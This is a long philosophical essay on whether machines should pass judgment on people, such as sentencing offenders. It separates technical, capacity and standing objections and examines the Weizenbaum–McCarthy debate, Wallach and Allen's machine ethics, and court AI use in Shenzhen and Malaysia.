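# Should Machines Judge People? Whether the Objections Rest on Human Capacities or on Technical Limits

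## What it means to judge a person, and three kinds of objection to machines doing it

Judges, doctors, examiners and welfare officers reach verdicts about people that determine what happens to them. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether a machine should ever do this. Some opponents expect machines to do it badly. Others think it would be wrong even if a machine did it well, perhaps because a machine feels nothing, or because it is not one of us. Better engineering might resolve objections about accuracy, but not objections about who is entitled to judge.

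Suppose a court has to sentence a first offender who stole money to pay a debt. The offender has pleaded guilty, so nobody disputes the facts, and the law allows anything from a fine to several months in prison. A human judge could read the file, hear the lawyers and decide the sentence. A machine could do this too, at least in the sense that a court could install one and impose whatever sentence it produced.

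Courts already use software for parts of judging. *"Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) recounts that an English judge, Birss, has described asking ChatGPT for a summary of an area of law and putting the result in a judgment. Courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen have used a language model in more than 600,000 cases since June 2024, according to the business news outlet Yicai in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). Malaysian courts have a system that proposes sentences. In all three places, a human still signs the judgment.

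### Predicting, classifying, recommending, sentencing

In the debt case, a machine might do any of four things. It might estimate the probability that the offender will steal again. It might classify the offence, say as theft from an employer below a certain value. It might recommend a sentence, which the judge is free to ignore. Or it might pass sentence, so that its output determines whether the offender goes to prison or goes home.

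Judging a person means reaching a verdict about what someone did, deserves, needs or is, where the verdict then governs how others treat them. "Verdict" here covers more than a jury's finding of guilt. A doctor who finds a patient unfit to make decisions has also judged that patient. A judgment in this sense has both content, which is the verdict about the person, and force, which is its effect on how others treat them. Only passing sentence has both in full. A prediction lacks the content because it is only a statement about the future. Two offenders could both have a 30% chance of reoffending, although one stole under threat from a lender and the other to cover gambling losses, and many people would think they deserve different sentences. Classification is closer to judgment, since it settles what the offender did in the eyes of the law, but it leaves open what the court should do about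 it. A recommendation has all the content of a sentence but none of its force, because someone else has to adopt it and answer for the result.

Justice N V Anjaria of India's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in a speech that IANS covered in *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026). In his view, AI can identify patterns across hundreds of cases but cannot decide what to do in a particular one.

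In a working court, the four jobs can merge even though they are distinct in principle. The clearest example is a statute that sends everyone above a certain risk score to prison, because calculating the score then in effect decides the sentence. Deference can have the same effect less visibly. A judge with forty cases to hear may accept the score without thinking further, and the prediction then determines how the court treats the offender, although nobody decided that it should.

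Malaysia offers some evidence on this, though its system recommends sentences rather than scoring risk. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), magistrates enter an offender's age, occupation, marital status, criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs, and the system returns a range of sentences based on past cases. The Malaysian government describes the output as a non-binding guideline. When a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu first used the system, in February 2020, it recommended nine months for a man who had pleaded guilty to a drug charge. The figure appeared on a huge screen in the courtroom, and the man got nine months. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* called the figure the technology's "verdict". The same magistrate gave a second man twelve months where the system had recommended ten,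 according to a report in the AI Incident Database. In that report, the defence lawyer fears that using AI "might affect the court's thinking in sentencing".

According to MalaysiaNow (2022), the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, later looked at cases from the two states that had piloted the system and found that judges had followed its recommendation in a third of them. So judges did not automatically accept what the system recommended, but it is hard to tell from the figures how much it influenced their sentences. A magistrate who imposed the recommended nine months might have chosen nine anyway, while one who imposed twelve months after seeing a recommendation of ten might otherwise have imposed eighteen.

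In Shenzhen's courts, the judge first reaches a provisional decision, the model drafts the reasoning for it, and the judge then revises the draft. Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project since its early days, regards this as only assistance. 第一财经 reports that some people inside the courts are less sure, and think software that drafts judgments or offers guidance on outcomes may in substance influence the decision. Liu concedes that the evidence is still thin, but also worries that a well-built argument for a judge's first impression may make it harder for the judge to notice that the impression was wrong.

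Some would have courts deliberately let machines decide cases. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Volokh (2019) imagines a program that first drafts opinions as a judge instructs and later proposes results. If judges keep finding its drafts persuasive enough to adopt, Volokh argues, it would make sense to let the program decide.

### Three kinds of objection

Suppose, then, that someone proposes to let a machine sentence the offender who stole to pay a debt, and that three people object.

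One kind of objection is that the machine will get it wrong. The file records the theft but not the lender's threats against the offender's family, so the machine will miss what an experienced judge would have drawn out with two questions. This is a technical-limit objection. It would no longer apply if the machine improved enough, for instance by learning to ask those two questions.

Another objection is that the machine does not care whether the offender's life is ruined, and has never itself owed money or feared arrest. On this view, a judge needs some concern for the defendant, and giving the sentence a concerned judge would have given is not enough. This is a capacity objection, meaning the claim that judging requires something inner or bodily, such as care or experience, that the machine lacks.

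The last objector says that judging the offender is none of the machine's business. The offender broke the rules of a community whose members have to live with one another, and it is for them to call the offender to account. People make the same complaint about a stranger who disciplines someone else's child. The stranger may be right about what the child deserves and still have no place punishing the child. This is an objection about standing, which concerns the judge's relation to the person judged rather than the judge's ability.

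People rarely say which kind of objection they are making, and one speaker will often mix two or three, so we need a way to tell them apart.

### Two tests

The equal-performance test is whether an objection would remain if the machine's verdicts and stated reasons were as good as the best human judge's. The test includes reasons because an offender told only the number of months to serve would have nothing to understand or to appeal against. Volokh likewise argues that machine judges would have to write explanatory opinions to be credible.

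Volokh's essay also contains a forerunner of the equal-performance test. In his Modified John Henry Test, a program and perhaps ten average human practitioners carry out the same tasks, and a panel of experts scores the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average practitioner. Volokh sets this lower bar because he wants to know when a court may hire the machine, and courts mostly hire ordinary judges. The higher bar of the equal-performance test works better for sorting objections, because if someone still objects to a machine that matches the best judge, the objection cannot be about the quality of its decisions.

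Scholars disagree about whether any good objection remains at that point. Volokh advises looking at the output and ignoring the method, and a reader who follows this advice will expect very few objections to remain. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, agrees that the common objections depend on differences in performance that progress could erase, but argues that one objection would stand even if nobody could tell the machine's decisions from a human judge's.

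For whatever remains there is the non-human-person test. Suppose that the judge is a feeling, caring being that is not human: a visitor from another planet, say, who is as good at the work as the best human judge and who minds what becomes of the offender. Does the objection remain? (Afrouzi also writes about a Martian judge, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but that Martian only predicts, from the movements of particles, what ink a human judge would have put on the page. The visitor in this test weighs the case.)

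Applying the two tests in order separates the three complaints about the debt case. The worry about the missed threat is technical, because it no longer applies once the machine performs as well as the best judge. The complaint that the machine does not care still applies then, since a machine can give an excellent sentence without caring. But it does not apply to the visitor, who does care, so it concerns a capacity. The complaint that the offender answers to fellow members of a community applies to the visitor as much as to the machine. An objection that remains after both tests concerns membership of the human community.

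Real objections can be tested in the same way. Liu gives two reasons for thinking that the model in Shenzhen will remain an assistant. The first is a technical limit, that AI cannot yet establish the facts of a case from complex evidence. The second is that even if it could, Chinese law would still hold the judge who gives a verdict responsible for it. The *Opinions* that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2022 on regulating and strengthening the applications of artificial intelligence likewise bar AI from replacing the judge in deciding cases, whatever level the technology reaches. Because of that last condition, the rule passes the equal-performance test by stipulation.

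Its result on the other test is less obvious. Another of the court's rules holds judges responsible for life for the quality of their cases. If the point is that a judge must be able to bear that responsibility, a visitor who could bear it would qualify, and the objection is about a capacity. If the judge must also be one of us, the objection is about membership. An objection about standing can therefore turn out to rest on a capacity.

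### Two confusions

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, holds that AI should never displace "the fundamentally human role of judging", in the words of Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Calling something fundamentally human can mean that only humans have shown it so far, as was true of holding a conversation until recently, or that nothing else could ever have it. The fact that all judges have been human supports only the first reading, which gives no reason to reject a machine that has since acquired the capacity. The second reading would give a reason, but it needs a separate argument.

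The word "limit" is similarly ambiguous. A limit on machines may be current, permanent, or shared by all judges, including humans. The philosopher Don Howard, in Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?*, warns against assuming that a current limit is permanent. For Howard, what artificial intelligence can do is always an empirical question, and confident claims about what science will never achieve have a poor record. In the 1830s, for example, Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the sun's chemical composition, while other scientists were working out how to determine it from sunlight.

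Howard also argues that humans share a limit critics find in machines. Critics object that a machine which has learned its moral competence from examples is a black box. Howard replies that a human being is one too, because people mostly act from habit and supply reasons afterwards if asked. A judge who sentences an offender to eight months may be unable to explain why it was not nine. Such opacity might be a reason to allow more appeals or to judge people less often, but it is not a reason to prefer the human judge.

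The tests do not show which limits are permanent. Perhaps no machine will ever draw out the story of the threatening lender as well as a good judge does. The objection would still be technical, because it rests on a difference in performance and would no longer apply if a machine did equally well, whether or not anyone ever builds one.

### Weizenbaum, Wallach and Allen

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designed the first computerised banking system before he went there in the 1960s, according to *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985). In 1966 he created ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed that people who used it believed it was intelligent. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes another reason for his concern. Weizenbaum was born in Germany, and the conduct of German academics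 under Hitler weighed on him when he looked at what his colleagues at MIT were doing.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argues that computers ought not to judge people. He repeated in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a hostile reviewer, that he could see no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. His objection does not rest on computers lacking intelligence, and he meant it to hold even as they improve.

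Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, which Wallach has since described as an early attempt to map a new field, argues for building machines that make moral decisions. Allen, who is not an ethicist by training, introduced himself in an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010) as a philosopher of science and of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition. With their colleague Iva Smit, the two had already proposed putting off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and asking instead how to make it behave acceptably. Their programme does not require machines to have an inner life, while Weizenbaum would oppose machine judgment however capable the machines were. The capacity and standing objections fall between these two positions.

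They did not wait because machines were already making decisions about people. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) give a small example in *Why Machine Ethics?*. Allen had driven from Texas nearly to the Pacific coast before trying to pay for petrol with a particular credit card. The card company's computer had flagged the account for a suspicious pattern of use, and the pump rejected the card. He telephoned the company, and a human agent listened to his story and removed the flag.

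## Weizenbaum's argument that computers ought not to judge

Weizenbaum came to think that computers ought not to judge people after he wrote ELIZA, a program that appeared to listen to them. ELIZA ran on a large shared computer at MIT, and people conversed with it by typing at a remote terminal. It could follow different scripts. The best known, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who followed Carl Rogers, an American psychologist whose method leaves most of the talking to the patient.

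Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, describes how Weizenbaum's program ELIZA worked. It scanned a typed sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of ranked keywords. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because someone who complains about everybody usually has a particular person in mind, so the program might answer "Who in particular are you thinking of". Each keyword had rules for splitting the sentence into pieces, which the program turned into a reply, usually a question. The program held no information about mothers, jobs or unhappiness. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview for this reason, because a therapist can profess to know almost nothing about the world without seeming strange.

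Weizenbaum expected people to find ELIZA less impressive once he had explained how it worked. His paper announcing the program aimed to make readers re-evaluate it, and remarked that few programs needed this more (Weizenbaum, 1966). Users were harder to disillusion than he expected. According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, some sat at the terminal for hours, and others would not let him record what they had typed because it was private. He later wrote that a short exposure to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

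Some psychiatrists saw conversational programs as a treatment. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966), a preliminary report on one such program, appeared in a medical journal the month after the ELIZA paper. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, called the program "the mad doctor", according to *This Date in UCSF History* (Torrey, 1969). Weizenbaum claimed that it was only a version of ELIZA, and a long feud followed, which the writer Pamela McCorduck recalls in the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*.

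Computer psychotherapy had an obvious appeal, because there were too few therapists and a program could treat any number of patients. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) describes how enthusiasts astonished Weizenbaum by hailing ELIZA as the foundation of an efficient electronic psychotherapy, and how his attempt to understand their reaction grew into *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

### What judges know

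John McCarthy, of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, took the opposing view. He asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Anyone who disagrees seems to have to list such things. But each item on the list, such as how to tell that a witness is frightened or what three months in prison do to a family, then becomes a task for engineers, and if they complete all the tasks, the objection no longer holds.

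Weizenbaum would not list what judges know. According to *Invention & Technology*, he called the idea of a computer serving as a judge, a therapist or a teacher "a monstrous obscenity". The remark may have been partly a loss of temper, but he had already given a reason for refusing questions of this sort. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he complained that in technology the question is "will it work?", whereas a simple person asks "is it good?", and that whoever dictates the questions largely determines the answers. Listing what judges know would concede that whether computers should judge depends on what they can know. He still held this view in the late 1990s, when he told Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, that debating feasibility with AI's enthusiasts was a losing game. He thought it equally foolish to take comfort in the machines' failures,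 since anyone who does so has made the machine the measure of human dignity.

Weizenbaum accordingly rejects a technical reading of his argument. He sets no bound on machine intelligence (page 210) and says it would be wrong to call something impossible for computers merely because nobody yet knows how to do it (page 198). Unlike a technical critic, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, much as they can flip coins (page 227, quoted in *Judging Computation*). He adds that some of these decisions may even turn out to be right, but that a computer must always reach them on "bases no human being should be willing to accept".

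So Weizenbaum had already imagined something like the equal-performance test and kept his objection, but he had not imagined quite all of it. The test supposes that the machine's stated reasons are as good as its verdicts, while his remark about coins suggests that he saw a machine's correct verdict as closer to a lucky one.

Weizenbaum's objection to the bases of a computer's decisions is partly expressed in his book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*. He writes on page 44 that a computer reaches its decision by logic alone, and that a logical process that can have only one outcome does not deserve to be called judgment. He borrowed the contrast in part from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had written that American policy-makers "did not judge; they calculated". But Arendt was describing people, and Weizenbaum's complaint applies as much to a magistrate who reads the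 sentence off a printed table as to a machine. If calculation is the fault, people can commit it too, and a further argument is needed to show that machines must always commit it.

In his writings of the 1970s, Weizenbaum makes at least four arguments that computers ought not to judge, and he seldom separates them. They concern how a computer gets its knowledge, how it treats the person it deals with, what that person comes to believe, and who is responsible for the result.

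### A mind with a different upbringing

In the spring of 1976, McCarthy circulated a hostile draft review of the book, in which he attributed to Weizenbaum the view that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. In his reply, Weizenbaum denied saying this and restated his argument from page 213. The argument runs as follows, with its moral premise written out.

1. What an intelligence can understand depends on its socialisation, meaning the knowledge it acquires from its experience of the world.
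2. A computer's socialisation must differ from a human being's.
3. So a computer's intelligence must always be alien to a certain range of human affairs.
4. Nobody and nothing should decide matters to which its intelligence is alien.
5. Judging people belongs to that range, so computers ought not to judge people.

Only the fourth step makes a moral claim. The first three are claims about how minds form, and evidence could count for or against them, although Weizenbaum presents them as necessary truths.

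For Weizenbaum, a different upbringing matters so much because the problems an organism faces largely define it, and people face problems that no machine could possibly face. The physicist Daniel Greenberger (1977) singled out this passage in *Book-review complaint*, a letter protesting that *Physics Today* had let McCarthy review a book that attacked McCarthy's own work. A human judge sentencing the offender who stole to pay a debt has probably never stolen anything. But the judge has needed money and dreaded disgrace, and knows what it is to have only so many years to live, some of which a sentence would use up.

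McCarthy answered within two days. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he argued that even a drastic difference in experience does not have to produce an alien mind. His example is people who cannot see, hear or speak. Their experience of the world differs enormously from other people's, yet those who overcome their handicaps develop surprisingly similar views of it.

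McCarthy's example refutes the first step if that step means that any large difference in experience prevents understanding. It is a weaker objection to the thought that Greenberger singled out. A deaf-blind child gets hungry, depends on adults, learns a human language by touch and grows up among people who regard the child as one of them. The child faces nearly all the problems that other children face, but has fewer channels of information about them. A computer may have those channels without facing the problems. (The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus emphasized the body's role in this far more than Weizenbaum did.) The example shows that understanding can survive the loss of sight and hearing, but no human example can show whether it would also survive the loss of hunger, dependence and company.

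Ten years later, McCarthy (1986) took a different approach in *Reply to Weizenbaum*. He suggested that a program might learn how humans operate through scientific experiment and come to know more about them than they know about themselves, just as humans know more about viruses, dogs and apes than these know about themselves. On this view, an alien intelligence may still know a great deal about people. McCarthy called this just an opinion, as he did Weizenbaum's view that nobody would ever succeed.

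As a claim about knowledge, this is hard to fault, since a vet knows things about a dog's kidneys that no dog knows. But the comparison also shows what Weizenbaum feared, because one could know a person as a biologist knows a virus and still have no idea what a reproach would mean to them. The two men's real disagreement is over whether a judge needs to understand what a reproach means to someone or only to predict its effects accurately, and neither argued the point at length.

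The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*, thought Weizenbaum's arguments about the limits of AI mostly repeated a personal faith, with one exception. Lederberg agreed that compassion and judgment draw on a knowledge of the world that needs "the life-long experience of having been human", which for Lederberg meant having shared love. But Lederberg added that we must make equally sure that the people we trust for moral leadership qualify on the same grounds. By this standard, a person who had never shared love would not be qualified to judge, so the qualification is a kind of experience that being human makes likely but does not guarantee.

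In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, written at the MIT AI Lab after a short seminar with Weizenbaum, Benjamin Kuipers (1976) expects an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer. Social scientists can say a good deal about how much culture a psychiatrist or a judge must share with a client. Kuipers concludes that a computer that shares too little is the wrong choice for the job, but he considers this a technical judgment, not a moral one.

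That would make the obstacle much less specific to machines. An able Canadian judge asked to settle a quarrel over family land in a Samoan village would miss most of what the quarrel is about, at least at first. Courts have imperfect remedies for this, such as local assessors, interpreters and long residence. But if a foreigner can narrow the gap in ten years, it is a matter of degree, which does not support Weizenbaum's "always". Developers now train language models on a vast amount of human writing about debt, shame and prison, which is much closer to an upbringing than anything a machine had in 1976. To defend his third step, Weizenbaum would have to say what reading can never supply, and the answer would presumably have to involve living a human life.

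The equal-performance test supposes that the machine's verdicts and reasons match the best judge's. Nobody could then point to a human affair that it has misunderstood in court, so anyone who inferred from its mistakes that it is alien must drop the objection. Weizenbaum's argument passes the test because he did not infer the alienness from mistakes, but his objection then rests on something that never shows in the machine's work.

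Weizenbaum would also exclude the visitor from another planet. He writes that "no other organism, and certainly no computer" can confront human problems in human terms (p. 223, quoted in Today in Science History's *Joesph Weizenbaum Quotes*). A caring visitor who had grown up where nobody owns anything would not know what it is to owe. By the rule of the two tests, an objection that excludes the visitor is about membership of the human community. But the rule needs refining here. Suppose that a human family had adopted the visitor in infancy, and that it had gone to school, borrowed money and worried about paying it back. Most of Weizenbaum's reasons would no longer apply, although the visitor would be no more human than before. He objects to the absence of a human past, so his argument is a capacity objection that happens to exclude most non-humans.

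### Less than a whole person

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), a Stanford memo written for the journal *Pharos*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan tried to state the book's theme in three lines. They are given here in slightly different words.

1. We do wrong if we have people treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe.
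3. Therefore it is wrong for us to command computers to perform tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

The first line is a moral principle. Buchanan cites page 266 of the book for it, where Weizenbaum says that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them. The second line is a factual claim about computers and language. Even if both are true, the conclusion does not follow, because someone can fail to understand a person fully without treating that person as less than whole. If failing to understand someone fully did amount to treating them as less than whole, human judges would be ruled out along with computers, since no judge fully understands a stranger after an afternoon in court.

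In the review, Buchanan instead attacked the moral principle, pointing out that it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous entities, "as in voting". It would be terrible for an election official to decide how much each ballot should count based on the voter's character and troubles. The same holds for parts of the law. Few drivers, for example, want the authorities to consider them as whole people before issuing a parking fine.

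Weizenbaum had something like a reply, though he addressed it to McCarthy. He allowed that many situations require a clinical attitude, and that a surgeon could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance from the patient. But he thought the surgeon should still inwardly perceive the patient as a whole person. This principle fits surgery better than voting, because nobody at a polling station keeps each voter's whole person in view, or ought to. It should be limited to decisions in which the particulars of a person's life matter, but Weizenbaum does not say how to tell which decisions these are. Sentencing seems to be one, since the reason for a theft and the effect of prison both bear on what the offender deserves.

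The surgeon example clarifies what "treating" someone as a whole person means. Two surgeons might make identical cuts while only one of them regards the patient as an object, so the wrong lies in the attitude behind the conduct. The objection therefore passes the equal-performance test, because a machine might give an offender the same sentence as a humane judge would, but without any regard for the offender. The objection does not apply to the visitor, who has that regard. It is a capacity objection, and it assumes that a machine cannot have such an attitude, a claim about minds that the surgeon example does nothing to establish.

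Weizenbaum's argument also counts against many people. Weizenbaum himself says that many surgeons come to see everybody, including themselves, as objects to cut and sew. A magistrate near the end of a long list of cases may be no better. Buchanan warned that the argument, pushed to extremes, would imply that even the worst human decision-makers are preferable to the best programs there will ever be. A defender could reply that a bad magistrate at least falls short of a standard that applies to magistrates, and that colleagues can say so. That is a reason to blame the magistrate, but a weaker reason for an offender to prefer a human magistrate to a computer.

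### How patients come to see themselves

Weizenbaum told McCarthy that he objected to automated therapy "basically" because he feared that it necessarily leads patients to regard themselves as mere objects. His objection did not concern the machine's knowledge or attitude. It combined this factual premise with the moral premise that nobody may lead a patient into a situation that forces, or even encourages, such a self-image. He thought the damage would also spread beyond the clinic, by giving everyone a picture of human beings that would do unacceptable harm to culture.

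The argument depends on the condition of the person judged, not on what machines can or cannot understand. The judge's inner workings matter only through what people believe about them. A patient who mistook a human therapist for a program would suffer this harm, while one who mistook a program for a human therapist would escape it.

Weizenbaum's argument depends on psychology, and his psychological evidence was thin. He argued mostly from history. In 1972 he wrote that the microscope helped to replace the idea of disease as divine punishment with the germ theory, and in doing so changed how people saw themselves. He expected the computer to have an effect of similar size. He also believed that men who worked daily with the Pentagon's computer systems had begun to think of men as machines. These are reasons to suspect that computers influence how people see themselves, but they fall far short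 of showing that a course of treatment necessarily has this effect on a patient. The only users Weizenbaum had observed closely were ELIZA's, and they had made the opposite mistake of taking the machine for a person. Somebody who confides in a program because it seems to understand does not obviously think less of humanity as a result.

Lederberg also doubted the history. In his review, he observed that the most savage tyrannies, including Nazism, never regarded people as mere mechanisms. They believed in a special vital force and held that one people or creed had more of it than others. Weizenbaum, who had fled Germany as a boy, saw a different connection. In his conversation with Pörksen, he recalled that the Nazis had portrayed Jews as vermin, and argued that calling the brain nothing more than a "meat machine" destroys reverence for people in a similar way. When Pörksen objected that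 nobody is helpless against such an image, Weizenbaum pointed to the cheering crowds. They may both have been right about crowds and images, but Lederberg's point still counts against the specific claim about the "meat machine", because it shows that contempt for people can flourish without the idea that they are machines.

Weizenbaum and McCarthy came closest to engaging with each other's arguments when they discussed cures. McCarthy could not see any objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient, and even to the surgeon. He could not see how a machine could cure anyone in a sufficiently full sense of the word. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities.

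Weizenbaum and McCarthy differ only in how they word their views on lobotomy, since both count the damage it does against the treatment. If damage to a patient's self-image is the same sort of damage, McCarthy can count that too. One of the questions he proposed for a public debate was whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, assuming the usual medical precautions for testing efficacy and side-effects. He wanted such proposals weighed by their costs and benefits once they became concrete, and he objected to calling them obscene. He asked how a poor graduate student in AI could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity. McCarthy had no program to recommend, and he thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature until people understood mental processes better.

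A trial could check whether loss of self-respect is a side-effect of treatment by a program. Researchers could ask patients how they see themselves before and after treatment, and compare those treated by a program with those who saw a therapist or, since therapists are scarce, nobody. McCarthy's framework can at least be used to describe the feared slow change in a whole culture, but that change would be much harder to measure because there is no second culture to compare it with.

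Weizenbaum wrote that the patient must never be led into regarding himself as a mere object, which sounds like a prohibition that no number of recoveries could outweigh. But a paragraph earlier he had called the resulting image of humanity prohibitively costly, and even a large cost can be weighed against a benefit. He does not seem to have decided which he meant. If he meant a prohibition, he should have given McCarthy an argument for it; otherwise, they disagreed mainly about the size of the cost, which nobody had measured.

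This objection survives the equal-performance test, because an offender who received an excellent sentence from a machine could still come to think of himself as an item in a process. The objection mostly lapses when the judge is the visitor, since being judged by a feeling creature from elsewhere might be humiliating but gives nobody a reason to think that people are machines. One would expect the same results from an objection based on human capacities, but this one does not claim that a judge needs any particular capacity. It would lapse without any change in the machines if people grew up with machine judges and did not feel diminished by them.

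### "What the machine says"

Weizenbaum made the last of the four arguments before the book, in the 1972 article, where he described how large computer systems were built in government and the armed forces. Teams of programmers assemble them over several years, adding whatever makes them work. By the time anyone uses them, most of the programmers have left. No single person or small team can then follow what goes on inside the system, and nobody dares to change it substantially in case it stops working. Decisions come to follow rules that no one knows explicitly, while the officials who rely on the system believe they are still making policy.

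Weizenbaum's examples were the programs that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games at the Pentagon, but he concluded more generally that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says". If no one is responsible, he thought, there is no question of justice and no basis for a challenge. He remembered that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". As a boy, Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine a human author, infer that author's values, and agree or disagree, whereas the Pentagon's systems, he wrote, have in a very real sense no authors.

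The argument's factual premises have held up well, and most people would accept its moral premise, that nobody should be subject to a decision that no one answers for and no one can contest. The argument is weakest in the step from "nobody understands it" to "nobody is responsible for it". Societies can assign responsibility, and often do so where understanding is poor, as when a dog's owner pays for a bite without understanding the dog. Kuipers drew the obvious practical conclusion that, until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, it must be "emphatically clear" that a human is responsible for whatever a machine does.

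Still, a human assigned to answer for the machine might not give the offender what Weizenbaum got from his father. Suppose an official has to answer for every sentence the court's machine passes but cannot explain any of them. The offender could sue the official but would still have nobody to argue with about the sentence.

Programs might be made easier to understand. Buchanan thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show its line of reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions and methods. Buchanan also wanted managers to understand the basis of its decisions and be willing to override them. Weizenbaum himself did not think programs had to be incomprehensible. His 1972 article contrasts the patchwork military systems with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. Barring programming errors, a user who rejects one of Mathlab's results must disagree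 with a particular mathematical theory, and can pursue that disagreement. Berry quotes Weizenbaum's later remark that incomprehensibility "is not a necessary property of even huge computer systems", so long as they are models of robust theories.

The equal-performance test separates two complaints in Weizenbaum's argument. The first, that nobody can examine or contest the machine's grounds, is a technical-limit objection, and much of what people now say about opaque systems repeats it. It no longer applies if the machine's reasons are as good as the best judge's and really are the reasons for its verdict. The second complaint, that nobody answers for the verdict, remains. The visitor could answer for one by defending it, regretting it or losing the post over it. This complaint is therefore about a capacity to be answerable, and it applies only where no human has taken on that responsibility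 for the machine. Later philosophers have tied answerability to the dignity of the person judged, but Weizenbaum's article does not.

### "Cannot" and "ought not"

McCarthy supposed that Weizenbaum's moral claim depended on his claim about understanding. He wrote that Weizenbaum apparently thought the alienness of computers was so well proved that all work on computer psychiatry was obscene in itself. On that reading, showing that a computer can understand people would also show that it is acceptable for it to treat them. This fits Weizenbaum's argument from upbringing but not his fear about self-image, since a program that understood its patients perfectly might still leave them feeling like objects.

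Weizenbaum's own wording makes him easy to misread. He concludes on page 227 that the relevant issues are ethical, that questions beginning with "can" will not settle them, and that only an "ought" can state the limits of what computers should do. The next sentence gives what he considers the most elementary insight, that nobody should at present give computers a task that calls for wisdom, "since we do not now have any ways of making computers wise". That objection rests on a technical limit, and it would no longer hold if somebody found a way to make computers wise. Yet earlier on the same page he says that the machine's bases for its decisions are "always and necessarily" unacceptable.

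The sentence with "now" may state only the least that even an enthusiast must grant, leaving the stronger claim to stand on its own. But Weizenbaum made the same shift elsewhere. In a 1985 interview he said that computers cannot, "in principle", ask value-laden questions, which is the kind of impossibility claim one would expect him to avoid. In The New York Review of Books in 1983, he warned against the latest promises by citing a 1958 boast by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that machines could already think, learn and create. Failed boasts are a reason to distrust forecasters, but they have no bearing on whether a machine that fulfilled the promises ought to serve as a judge.

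Lederberg was quick to describe Weizenbaum as oscillating between disparaging what AI had achieved, dismay at people's dependence on it, and concern about how they would abuse it if it succeeded. A critic can consistently hold all three views, but it is a mistake to base the concern about abuse on criticism of what AI has achieved so far, because the machines may improve.

Angus admired the book but complained that it gives no account of what judgment is, and without one the slide is hard to avoid. Weizenbaum describes at length what calculation leaves out: context, history, the body, and the shared concerns of ordinary life. Angus saw a problem with treating judgment as staying close to these things, because people who must think within the contexts they have inherited can never criticise them. A judge who knew only the customs of the town would convict whomever the town disliked. Good judges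 sometimes have to look beyond the way of life they share with the people they judge. Weizenbaum calls what they need wisdom and says that nobody knows how to give it to a computer, but he does not explain how anyone could tell whether a computer had it.

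## Wallach and Allen's case for machines that make moral decisions

Weizenbaum opposed giving computers tasks that call for wisdom. Thirty years later, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen started from the fact that people were doing it anyway. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen and colleagues discuss driverless trains, which London Underground first tested in 1964 and several cities were running by 2006. A runaway train might come to a fork with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and its software would not treat this as a moral choice. In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) call such software "ethically blind".

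Across the two works, their argument goes roughly like this.

1. Machines already make choices that affect people, often without a human checking each one.
2. As machines become more complex and work in more varied settings, their designers can no longer foresee every situation and settle the right response beforehand.
3. A machine that takes no account of harm will cause some harm that it could have avoided.
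4. So engineers should build machines that can recognise moral considerations and weigh them when choosing what to do.

The second step closely resembles Weizenbaum's observation about the Pentagon's patchwork systems, which he took as a reason not to rely on such machines. Allen and colleagues conclude instead that the machine itself needs some moral competence, because its designers cannot supply all of it in advance. They point out that nobody blames a toaster for catching fire, but a machine's blamelessness does little to protect the people it might harm.

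The conclusion follows only if people are going to use the machines. Wallach accepts this in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), and says that the alternative is to stop developing autonomous systems for an ever wider range of activities. The argument is about what engineers should do if machines will be making decisions, and it does not show that machines should make them.

### Acting as if they were moral

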